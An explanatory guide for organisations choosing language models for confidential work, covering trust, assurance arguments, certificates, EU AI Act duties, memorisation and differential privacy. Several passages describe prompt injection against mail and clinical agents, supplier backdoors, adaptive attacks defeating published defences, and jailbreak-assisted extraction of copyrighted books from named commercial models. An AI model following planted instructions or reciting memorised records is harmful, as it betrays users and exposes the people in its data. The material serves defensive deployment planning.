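# Choosing a language model for private or security-critical work: trustworthiness, interpretability and the evidence

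## What a deployer chooses and what can go wrong

Large language models are computer programs that write, summarise, translate and answer questions in ordinary language. Hospitals, banks, law firms, ministries and software companies want to use them on confidential records, or for tasks where a mistake does damage that is hard to undo. The deployer is the organisation that uses a model for a given task and is responsible for the result. It must decide which model may see the data and what that model may do with them, usually knowing little about how the model works internally and often without controlling the machines that run it.

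### Models, parameters, context and agents

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves chance, so the same request can get different answers.

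The parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside that function that determine what it does. There are often hundreds of billions of them, and they are learned in training rather than set by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first run the network through billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This pre-training takes weeks or months. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more specific body of material, so that it follows instructions, refuses certain requests or handles a specialist field. A deployer can also fine-tune a model, for instance on its own case files. This produces a new set of parameters, which may carry traces of the files.

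An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not its developer has published the training data. A hosted model runs on the machines of a provider, a company that sells access to it through a programming interface (API). Many providers host open-weight models, so a model can be both. A hospital could run an open-weight model on its own machines, but it can't infer from the label "open-weight" where a given vendor runs the model or who can read the input there.

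Ordinary use doesn't change a model's parameters. The context changes from one request to the next. It comprises all the text the model receives before it answers: the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request, documents fetched by a search, notes from earlier sessions and the results of tools. Fetching documents into the context lets a model whose training ended last year answer a question about a patient who arrived this morning. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem this also creates. The deployer's instructions should outrank the user's input, and both should outrank a web page or an attachment, but the model receives all of it as tokens in a single sequence, and nothing in current models enforces the ranking.

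An agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can cause actions such as sending mail or running code. The model writes a request for a tool, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context. The model then continues from there. Some agents also start other agents for parts of a task.

### What the deployer is choosing

The model is only one part of the system a deployer runs, so the common question of which model is safe enough for patient data or government papers leaves out most of that system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The EU AI Act makes the same distinction in *Recital 97*, under which models are essential components of AI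 systems but do not count as AI systems on their own.

A deployer chooses a combination of model, version, host and surrounding software. The version matters because developers keep changing their products after release, often through further fine-tuning, so an earlier test may have covered parameters that are no longer in use anywhere. The host matters because whoever runs the machines can see what passes through them and controls how the model runs. This raises the question of service integrity, meaning whether a provider runs the model the customer contracted for and bills for what was used. The surrounding software determines which documents enter the context, which filters check the output, and whether a bad answer is only shown on a screen or is sent as an e-mail.

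Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that when a model has tools and memory and works on long tasks, evaluation results may depend substantially on its configuration. They want every evaluation report to record the system version, the environment, the task and the criteria for success. A deployer should check how closely the tested configuration resembles its own. The same model weights can run on a closed network with no tools or behind a reseller's gateway with permission to send email, and a score from the first setting is weak evidence of how the system will perform in the second.

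### Four forms of deployment

Zhou and colleagues split a language-model service into five layers. The bottom layer is the supply of the model's training data, parameters and fine-tuned variants. The second is the serving software, which schedules requests and shares the chips among customers. The third is the interface, which checks who is calling, enforces limits and counts tokens for billing. The fourth assembles the context. The fifth covers output and its consequences, including an agent's actions. Who controls which layer depends on the form of deployment.

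| Form | Supply, serving and interface | Assembly of the context | What the deployer must take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public API | The provider | The deployer, or a software firm working for it | Which model runs, what happens to the data, whether the bill is right |
| Private or dedicated | Parameters from a developer, running in an environment that the deployer controls or audits | The deployer, or a software firm working for it | Where the parameters came from; under a mere audit, also the operator |
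| Through a reseller | An upstream provider, by the reseller's account, with the reseller in between | The deployer, or a software firm working for it | Everything in the first row, and the reseller |
| Decentralised or edge | Several parties, each running some layers or a part of the model | Varies | Each party whose machine takes part |

A deployer who uses a public API sees only the interface. This is the usual arrangement because few organisations have the chips and engineers to run a large model themselves.

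Private deployment is common in finance, healthcare and government. It may mean running an open-weight model on the deployer's own servers or using a provider's closed model in a dedicated environment. With an open-weight model, the deployer can keep one fixed copy for as long as it likes, which makes testing much more meaningful. But nobody can recall that copy, so if the developer finds a fault, the deployer has to learn of it and replace the copy itself. Open-weight models are also less capable, and Bengio and colleagues put them three to twelve months behind the frontier, depending on the ability.

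Resellers, aggregation platforms and gateways relay requests between customers and providers. One contract can conveniently cover many models, but the customer cannot easily check that a request reaches the model named on the invoice. Decentralised and edge deployments are harder to generalise about. A small model that runs entirely on a doctor's laptop keeps the data there, while a large model split across machines with different owners sends intermediate results through all of them.

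The legal roles of deployer and provider can overlap. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A provider is anyone who develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A hospital that commissions an assistant and runs it under its own name, without selling access to it, may therefore be both.

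### Who might attack

The most obvious adversary is a user. Someone with an ordinary account can try to get the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse (a jailbreak), to extract the deployer's instructions or other people's data, or to run up the bill. If the provider lets customers upload fine-tuning data, a hostile customer can also change how the fine-tuned model behaves.

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content they control and the model reads, such as a web page, document, e-mail or tool response, so that the model serves the attacker instead of the user. The attacker needs no account to do this, and the user is typically the victim.

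Other customers of the same service are a less familiar risk. To save computing time, serving software processes requests from several customers together and may reuse work it did for one customer when answering another. Differences in response time can then reveal something about what another customer sent. An eavesdropper on the network sees only the size and timing of encrypted packets, but these can also reveal something about their contents.

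The provider, or any intermediary, can also be a threat. It has full access to prompts and outputs, and it could read them, run a cheaper model than the one in the contract, or overstate usage. The harm can be unintentional, for example if a hospital's data leaks from the provider's logs.

The last risk comes from the suppliers of training data, parameters and the software that loads them. A supplier can plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. It can also ship a model file that takes over the computer of whoever opens it.

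One party can hold more than one of these positions, as when a customer also writes some of the documents that a shared assistant retrieves. The positions also depend heavily on the form of deployment. A deployer that moves a model onto its own machines eliminates about half of the list, because it no longer faces risks from the provider or fellow customers. It is still exposed to hostile users and hostile documents, and it relies more on its suppliers because there is no provider to intercept a bad file.

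### Safety, security and privacy

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a platform for testing language models, separates failures by how they come about. A safety failure happens unintentionally in normal use. For example, an assistant might draft a discharge letter with the wrong dose. A security failure happens under attack, as when a planted instruction in a scanned referral causes the assistant to leave an allergy out of its summary. A privacy failure is an improper disclosure, such as mentioning a patient's psychiatric history in a letter confirming to an employer that the patient is fit for work. This is a privacy failure even if everything in the letter is true and nobody attacked the system.

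Sources use these terms differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses two categories, unintended harm and intentional attack, and places confidentiality under security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats malicious use as part of safety. For a deployer with confidential records, keeping privacy as a separate category seems better, because a team that looked only for attackers, or only for factual errors, would miss the employer's letter.

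A safeguard against accidents may not stop an attack. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a message sent over a noisy channel. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the recipient notice random corruption, but it is useless against an opponent who changes the message and computes a new checksum to match. Detecting this kind of change requires cryptography and a secret key. Similarly, a thousand ordinary letters drafted correctly by a language model are decent evidence of how it handles ordinary letters, but almost no evidence of how it handles a letter written to mislead it.

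Still, one kind of failure often leads to another. In the referral example, an attack ends in a medical error. A flaw in normal use can also help attackers, who can exploit a model that is too ready to follow any instruction. Training a model hard against attacks, in turn, may make it less accurate on harmless input. Deniz and colleagues also count over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, as a safety failure. It could, for example, keep a doctor from finding out the toxic dose of a common drug.

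### A hospital, a mail agent and a ministry

A system is trustworthy only for a stated use and against stated threats, so a deployer has to begin by specifying which outcomes must not happen. These outcomes differ greatly between the following three deployments.

The first is a hospital assistant that reads patient records and drafts letters, which a clinician checks and signs. Such assistants are already in routine use. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes one at a European university hospital, where an open-weight model runs on the hospital's own network inside the record system. After a pilot with 28 physicians, 1,028 people used it over five months, mostly to find information, summarise files and draft notes. Nation.Cymru's *AI cuts time spent writing clinic letters by 70%* (2026) reports that the Cardiff and Vale health board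 in Wales has tried out a tool that turns clinical conversations into draft notes. A patient's details must not reach anyone without a right to them, whether another patient, a curious colleague, a provider acting outside its contract or a later user of a model fine-tuned on the records. False statements in a draft letter must also not get past a tired clinician.

The mail agent reads an office's incoming messages and acts on them by replying, filing, forwarding and changing appointments. Anyone who knows the address can put text into its context. It cannot ignore requests from strangers, because handling them is its job. It therefore has to tell a legitimate request, such as "please move our meeting to Thursday", from an equally polite but illegitimate one, such as "please forward the last ten invoices". It must not use its owner's authority for a stranger's ends by sending out confidential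 mail, approving a payment or installing malicious software. Six cyber-security agencies from five countries discuss this danger in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They cite an e-mail assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of overly broad permissions, and they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In many offices, that rule would bar a mail agent from handling most of the mail.

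In the last case, a ministry runs an open-weight model on servers with no connection to any outside network, and officials use it to search and summarise restricted papers. Staff carry the model in on a physical medium. No provider sees the requests, no outside customer shares the machines, and an instruction hidden in a document cannot make the model send anything over the internet. The ministry must still prevent officials from using the assistant to get information from files they are not cleared to open. It must also prevent hidden behaviour introduced by a supplier from distorting the summaries on which ministers act, which could happen without any data leaving the building. Because no provider monitors or repairs the model, the ministry has to detect such a fault itself.

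## Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

A deployer that has listed the outcomes it cannot accept still needs grounds for believing that a particular system will avoid them. Trust is the attitude of a deployer that relies on a system while knowing that the system may fail and that failure would do harm. A system is trustworthy if it does what the deployer relies on it to do, in a stated use and against stated threats. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a stated claim about the system. A deployer with good assurance trusts a system because of what the system does, while trust without assurance turns out well only by luck.

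### Trust and mere reliance

Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. In 1986, Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by how failure affects people. Someone who merely relied on a thing, such as an alarm clock, is disappointed when it fails, whereas someone who trusted a person can be betrayed. Baier's words were "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later authors ignore the milder option.

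On Baier's account, a hospital relies on a language model much as it relies on a lift, but it trusts the people at the provider who promised not to keep its letters. Judging the provider therefore takes more than a failure rate, which is most of what one needs to know about a lift. The hospital also has to consider what the company wants and what it could do unobserved.

Other philosophers define trust without the extra factor. On what Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, to trust someone is to judge that the risk of relying on them is low. Critics object that this erases the difference between trust and reliance, but the objection matters little to a deployer deciding whether to let a model see patient records, because that decision is about reliance under risk.

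The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that, beyond some point, the more we monitor and constrain other people, the less we trust them. Although this would be a loss between friends, it is usually a gain for a deployer, because each effective check reduces what the deployer has to take on trust.

### Trust in a stated contract

Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that all trust in AI is trust that a system will keep to some contract, meaning any stated expectation about its behaviour, legal or otherwise. A person trusts a model with respect to a contract if they believe the model can keep it and accept being vulnerable to the model's actions. If the person perceives no risk, there is no trust. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract.

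A model capable of keeping two patients' details separate may still sometimes mix them up, and the hospital needs to know how often. *Trust in AI* (2022) therefore replaces the yes-or-no property of capability with a score, the subjective likelihood that a model will fulfil the contract, given the available evidence about its behaviour. Decision-makers then weigh the score against the consequences of failure. A 99% chance of success may be enough for filing newsletters but far too low for approving payments.

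The phrase "a trustworthy model" means little unless the contract is named. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) compares five lists of what makes AI trustworthy. Privacy and fairness recur in them, while other items appear in only one, and the right mix depends on the setting. Some items conflict. For example, explanations of a model's decisions help an honest user, but an attacker can use them to recover private information or copy the model.

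Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. One way to test this is to change how well the system keeps the contract and see whether people's trust changes too.

### Unwarranted trust and unprovable soundness

If clinicians trust the letter-drafting assistant because it has a clean interface and writes confident, well-formed prose, their trust is unwarranted, even if the model is excellent. They would trust a worse model behind the same interface just as much. Jacovi and Miller cite an interface that increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy, and an experiment in which even data scientists came to trust models without warrant. They propose measuring trust, changing the model's real performance, and measuring trust again. A hospital could do this in a training exercise with fictitious patients, by degrading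 the model and observing whether clinicians start checking drafts more carefully.

Conversely, a system can be trustworthy even though nobody can show that it is. The ministry's open-weight model might contain no backdoor and summarise restricted papers faithfully, which would make it trustworthy for that use. But the ministry has no record of how the supplier trained it and no test that could exclude a hidden trigger. If the ministry used such a model anyway, its trust would be "well-grounded" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, because the model is trustworthy, but not "justified", because the ministry lacks good evidence. Trust can also be justified but misplaced, as it would be if a hospital tested its assistant thoroughly and still missed a fault that affects only twins with the same surname and date of birth.

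A ministry that rejects the sound model loses a useful tool, a loss Jacovi and Miller call disuse, but it still makes the right decision on the evidence it has. It would need better evidence, rather than more confidence, to improve its position.

Trust that is warranted in Jacovi and Miller's causal sense can also fall short of assurance. A clinician who has used the assistant for a year may trust it because it works well, without being able to show anyone why. That trust is warranted, but it gives the hospital's data-protection officer no evidence to examine.

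### An assurance argument for one claim

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common safety case format with three components. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing. Evidence is a test result, record or other artefact that establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, often by splitting the claim into smaller ones.

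The claim "no patient's data will appear in another patient's letter" is too strict, because a newborn's letter may properly mention the mother's infection. It is also too loose, because a flawless letter could still go to the wrong address, and it doesn't specify which system it covers. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots and other machines that act in the physical world, recommends that the top-level claim identify the system and model versions, the tasks, the tools, the operating conditions and the criteria for acceptable risk.

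A better claim would be: "With this model version and these settings, on the hospital's own servers, no signed letter contains information from another patient's record unless it is relevant to the recipient's care and the hospital may disclose it." Letters sent to the wrong address need a separate claim. The argument for the claim quoted here could run as follows.

| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | What could make it false |
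| --- | --- | --- |
| The software puts only the right patient's record into the context | Review of the code that fetches documents; attempts by testers to fetch a second record | A wrong or duplicated patient number |
| That record contains no stray documents | Staff checks on a random sample of files | Misfiled scans |
| The model's parameters hold no patient data | The history of its training and fine-tuning; attempts to extract known records | Fine-tuning on case files |
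| Nothing carries over from earlier requests | Settings and logs; tests with marked, fictitious patients | An update that switches on memory |
| Clinicians catch what remains | A trial in which staff plant errors in drafts and count how many clinicians find | Fatigue and time pressure |

The argument is that another patient's data can reach a draft only through the context, the parameters or something left over from an earlier request, and that the hospital has closed these routes. Its weakest part may be the claim that there are no other routes. A clinician who pastes a paragraph from the wrong file opens a route that the table doesn't cover, and the only remaining safeguard is that clinician's final check. The smaller claims can also fail together. If the patient number is wrong, the software fetches the wrong record, and a filter that checks the draft against the same number will pass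 it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such common causes.

Testing many letters cannot by itself establish that no letter will fail. If the true failure rate is p and failures are independent, the chance of seeing n clean letters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 3,000 clean letters rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly one in a thousand. A hospital that sends 200,000 letters a year could still have 200 failures a year. The calculation also assumes that the tested letters resemble the real ones and that nobody is trying to cause a failure. To establish that no letter will fail, the hospital has to rely mainly on software that keeps the second record out of the context.

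The hospital could also make a weaker claim. Lee and colleagues describe comparative arguments, which show that a system is no worse than an existing baseline. Staff who type letters by hand also mix patients up, so the hospital could claim that the system does so no more often than they do. It can test that claim if it knows how often staff make the mistake now.

Test results from a different configuration are weak evidence. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) goes further, with a ledger in which evidence about an agent in one deployment cannot be used for another. That is probably too strict for two hospitals with the same software and settings. The second could reasonably start from the first one's results, but it should at least repeat the tests that depend on its own patient numbers, files and staff.

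### Safety cases

A safety case is a documented argument of this kind that a whole system is acceptably safe in a given context. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long written them. Lee and colleagues explain that the method worked there because engineers build to precise specifications, can list the hazards systematically and can expect the same input to produce the same output. Once they validate the design, the argument largely holds until the design changes.

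Language models disrupt most of this. Developers discover what a model can do after training it, and its behaviour can change with the prompt or with fine-tuning. Evaluators often lack a correct answer to compare its output with. Version changes may be the most awkward problem for a deployer, since the hospital may have an excellent safety case for a hosted model that the provider no longer runs.

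Developers have begun to use the term "safety case". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. These documents concern the risks of training powerful models, so even a perfect one would not show whether a hospital's software retrieves the right file.

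Safety cases are open to bias because the people who write them usually want the system approved and can select evidence that supports approval. Lee and colleagues propose that regulators or accredited third parties check the case for completeness and verify the evidence. A deployer that writes its own case could at least ask someone who gains nothing from the launch to look for flaws in it.

### How strong a guarantee is

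The evidence for a smaller claim can range from a mathematical proof to brief testing. Zhou and colleagues, who evaluated 50 defences for language-model services, sort the guarantees into six kinds. They don't rank the six, but one can order them roughly by how much a deployer has to assume, from least to most.

| Kind of guarantee | Example | What the deployer has to assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
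| Cryptographic | A protocol that computes an answer without showing the provider the question | Certain mathematical problems are hard, the parties behave as the protocol requires, and the code is correct |
| Differential privacy | Training with added noise, which limits what outputs can reveal about any one record | The trainer applied the method correctly and set a strict enough limit |
| Structural | Software that never lets untrusted text determine which tools an agent uses | The software enforces the rule everywhere |
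| Hardware-based | A chip that shields a computation from the machine's operator | The manufacturer is honest and nobody has found a way around the shield |
| Statistical | A comparison of a provider's outputs with those of the published model | The sample resembles real use, and the test's error rate is tolerable |
| Empirical | A model that resisted every attack the testers tried | Future attackers will do no better than the testers |

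The middle of this order is debatable, because a structural guarantee built on careless code is worth less than a good chip. Putting empirical results at the bottom is easier to defend, because they depend on how hard the testers tried. Zhou and colleagues looked at 20 defences designed to keep a model to its rules and found that only five had undergone a full adaptive evaluation, in which attackers know the defence and tailor their attacks to it. Another team attacked twelve published defences this way and got past all of them.

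Even a strong guarantee is useful only if it addresses the relevant risk. Cryptography that hides a question from the provider does not stop the model from putting the wrong patient's allergy in a letter. A guarantee for one part of a system may also fail when that part is combined with others. Zhou and colleagues point out that differential privacy for a model can fail once the surrounding software filters outputs in a way that reveals whether a record was in the training data. They conclude that an assurance claim has to state which layers of the service it covers.

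Many deployers cannot get the strongest kinds of assurance. Customers can adopt 20 of the 50 defences on their own, but none of the ten cryptographic or hardware mechanisms that protect against the provider. A hospital that runs its own model doesn't need those ten and can focus on structural controls, which it can build itself.

### What certificates and other documents cover

Vendors rarely offer a deployer an assurance argument. They offer documents, most of which concern the vendor's organisation and not the deployer's system.

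A system card, the developer's own account of a particular release, is the source most specific to the model. It usually includes test results and known weaknesses. But the developer chooses the tests and settings, and cannot test the deployer's documents, tools or staff.

A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, such as who can access customer data. Security is always in scope, while confidentiality, privacy, availability and processing integrity are optional. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period. Both types can support a claim that the provider's staff can't casually read the hospital's prompts, but they don't normally cover whether the model's answers are right or whether it follows a planted instruction.

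ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certifier checks that the organisation has policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews. According to Zhou and colleagues, its controls address most security goals only at this management level. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a voluntary guide with no official certificate, so "aligned with NIST" is typically the vendor's own description. The framework's supplement on generative AI covers privacy, information security and the provenance of content, but does not list resource abuse, such as requests designed to run up a customer's bill.

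Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations and found none that requires customers to be able to verify which model processed a request or how many tokens it used. Even if a vendor complies with all of them, its customers may still have to take both on trust.

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its duties depend on the category of system. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist poisoned training data, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Under Article 26, deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. A tool that only drafts letters may fall outside the high-risk category. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing and provide cybersecurity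 protection. Article 50 requires machine-readable marking of synthetic content.

The duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine them followed a year later. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Deployers should check the amended text before relying on these dates.

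The documents a provider prepares under the Act may have little relevance to a deployer's concerns. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses systemic risks under the Act and catastrophic risks under a US law. Sending one patient's psychiatric history to the wrong person would be a serious matter for a hospital, but it would not count as catastrophic under that law.

Outside audits may eventually provide more evidence. On 29 September 2026, six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" in the accord simply means AI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines that followed. By 31 December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are each to hire an external auditor, form an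 internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for completing the audits, so a deployer choosing a model now can't count on having their findings.

The value of such an audit will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover conflicts of interest and publication, which is encouraging. Because the pilot assesses OpenAI's own models and safeguards, a deployer would still have to work out how any findings apply to its own use.

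Developers have also been disclosing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their models. The average in the December 2025 edition was 40, down from 58 the year before, although the set of companies and the indicators had also changed. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were especially secretive about training data, which the ministry would need to know about. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent, but it grades companies' safety efforts rather than disclosure as such. A high score on either index would not show that a model suits a given task, though IBM's 95 does mean that a deployer has more to examine.

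### "The vendor is reputable and certified"

Many purchasing decisions rest on an argument like this:

1. The vendor has a good reputation and holds recognised certificates.
2. A vendor with that record follows sound procedures in building, running and protecting its models.
3. If a vendor follows sound procedures, its model is fit for this use.
4. Therefore, the model is fit for this use.

The deployer can and should check the facts about the vendor, because a certificate may have expired or cover a different service. A certificate is reasonable but imperfect evidence of sound procedures, at least within its scope. Reputation is a different kind of evidence, because it gives the vendor something to lose. The philosopher Russell Hardin built a theory of trust on this idea, in which trustworthy people take our interests into account because they want to maintain the relationship. The Stanford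 Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone can maintain a relationship while ignoring those of our interests whose neglect we would never notice. Reputation is therefore weakest as evidence where customers cannot check, such as when a provider quietly substitutes a cheaper model.

The argument wrongly assumes that a model is fit for this use if its vendor follows sound procedures. Suppose the vendor does everything right, but the hospital connects the model to a record search that sometimes returns both twins' records when only one twin's are needed. The model summarises what it receives, and one twin's diagnosis ends up in the other's letter.

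A small clinic may have no team to test models and may reasonably depend on somebody else's judgement, as people do when they choose a doctor who trained at a demanding school. Jacovi and Miller accept expert opinion as a source of warranted trust, but they require an evaluation to resemble the cases in which people will later rely on the system. Medical school examinations partly meet this condition because they test medicine, but an audit of a vendor's management procedures does not meet it because it doesn't test the clinic's letters.

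To repair the argument, the deployer must replace the failed premise with evidence about the system it will run. Someone must test that model version, with the same settings and tools, on cases like the deployer's and against the threats the deployer has listed. For the clinic, the tester could be the supplier of its record software or a larger hospital with the same installation. The provider must also commit to serving the tested version and announcing changes, and the deployer must repeat the relevant tests after each change. The vendor's certificates then support the narrower claims they cover, such as who at the provider can read the clinic's prompts.

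## What a model reveals of its training data and of the user's data

A language model can leak confidential information in two ways, which deployers often confuse. It can reproduce text from its training data, including records used to fine-tune it. Any text it has memorized is stored in its parameters and can therefore reach anyone who uses the model. The model can also disclose information from its context, for example when software fetches a patient record and the model puts the wrong detail from it in a letter. The two leaks need different remedies, and preventing one does not prevent the other.

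### Memorisation and extraction

A model memorises training text when it stores the text in its parameters in a form it can reproduce. Extraction means getting that text out through prompts. In the usual test, researchers take a 100-token passage from the training data, give the model the first 50 tokens and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. Fifty tokens is about 38 English words, and a model is extremely unlikely to match that many by chance.

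This test misses a good deal of memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) explains that the test checks only one continuation, built from the model's most likely next token at each step, and doesn't count it if it differs even trivially from the original. In an example from *The Great Gatsby* with Llama 1 13B, an old open-weight model, that continuation differed slightly from the book, so the test would record no memorisation. With ordinary random sampling, however, the model would produce the exact passage about one time in seven. The probability rises to at least 36% when two slightly altered versions are included.

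Cooper and colleagues could extract 1.42% of the Wikipedia sequences they tried from OLMo 2 32B when they required exact matches, and 2.57% when they allowed small differences. A near-exact copy can still reveal private information such as a diagnosis, so a deployer should ask how a vendor counted matches before relying on a low memorisation rate.

### Books recovered from commercial models

Providers of hosted models add safeguards against recitation, such as trained refusals and filters on the output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025 with thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word, and divided the total by the length of the book. These are their results for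 the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Jailbreak needed | Cost of the main run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce more than 94% of each of four books, two of them in copyright. Most of their other attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. As a check, they tried a novel published after the developers had finished collecting training data, and recovered nothing.

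The figures in the table can't be used to rank the models, because Ahmed and colleagues picked different settings for each model to get as much text as they could, and each figure comes from a single run. GPT-4.1's low score is also weak evidence of how much of the book it had memorised, because it refused to continue after the first chapter. It sometimes complied later with a request it had just refused.

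For a deployer, safeguards around a model are a poor substitute for keeping confidential text out of its training data. The percentages don't transfer to patient records, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model had memorised heavily, and popular novels exist online in many copies. A record that appeared once among trillions of tokens would be much harder to extract. Fine-tuning is more dangerous because it runs a small set of records through the model several times.

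### Fine-tuning on patient records

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured memorization in two open-weight models, each with eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven health system. Fine-tuning raised the share of test cases in which Llama 3's first suggestion was right from 48.6% to 54.8%.

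They then gave the models excerpts from the training records and checked whether the output matched at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original. Llama 3's match rate rose from zero before fine-tuning to 2.3% afterwards with 50-token excerpts, and from 7.2% to 28.2% with 500-token excerpts. The model had not yet seen the records when it scored 7.2%, so those matches can't be memorisation. They probably come from stock phrases in hospital notes.

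Across 10,000 responses, the fine-tuned Llama 3 reproduced 3,192 identifying items: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Li and colleagues deliberately left identifiers in the records, whereas a hospital would normally run software to remove them first. Such software helps but doesn't give enough protection. In 200 outputs that overlapped with the records, the researchers found 30 identifying items that a leading detection tool had missed. They also found 98 sensitive details that don't count as standard identifiers, such as substance use, family relationships and treatments.

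Stopping training early doesn't solve the problem either. In the second model, memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Later training may not erase much of what a model has memorised. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a medical model on a new task, it retained up to 87% of the passages it had memorised from earlier medical texts.

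An outsider who knows nothing about a patient would find extraction harder than Li and colleagues did, because they started from real excerpts. But a colleague or relative may know enough to start from. The hospital should therefore treat the fine-tuned parameters as no less sensitive than the records, and give access only to people who are allowed to see all the records. This is a strong reason to fetch records into the context instead of training on them, since the software can then check for each request whether the user is allowed to open the file. The reason is even stronger for the ministry, where officials hold different clearances and a model trained on everyone's papers has no reliable way to limit each official to the papers they are cleared to see.

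### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what a trained model can reveal about any single record. A randomised training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Pr stands for probability, and the result is the trained model. The inequality means that training would have been nearly as likely to produce the same model without the record. The number ε limits how much more likely one record can make any result, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Smaller values give stronger privacy. If both were zero, no record could affect the model, and it would learn nothing.

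A survey illustrates the idea. A hospital asks its patients whether they use illegal drugs, and each patient secretly flips a coin. A patient who gets heads tells the truth, and one who gets tails flips again and says yes for heads or no for tails. A drug user then says yes with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4. Each answer is at most three times as likely from one group as from the other, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero. A yes proves little about the person who gave it, but the hospital can still estimate the overall rate. The expected share of yes answers is 1/4 plus half the true rate, so if 40% say yes, about 30% use drugs.

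Private training also relies on noise. At each step, the software limits how far any one example can move the parameters, then adds random numbers to the change.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. It was the largest open-weight model of its kind when it appeared. Its ε is at most 2 and its δ about one in nine billion. Since e² is about 7.4, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a given sequence was in the training data could, in the worst case, become about 88% sure by studying the model. When the developers tested around a million samples of training text, they detected no memorisation, although they had detected some in every ordinary Gemma model.

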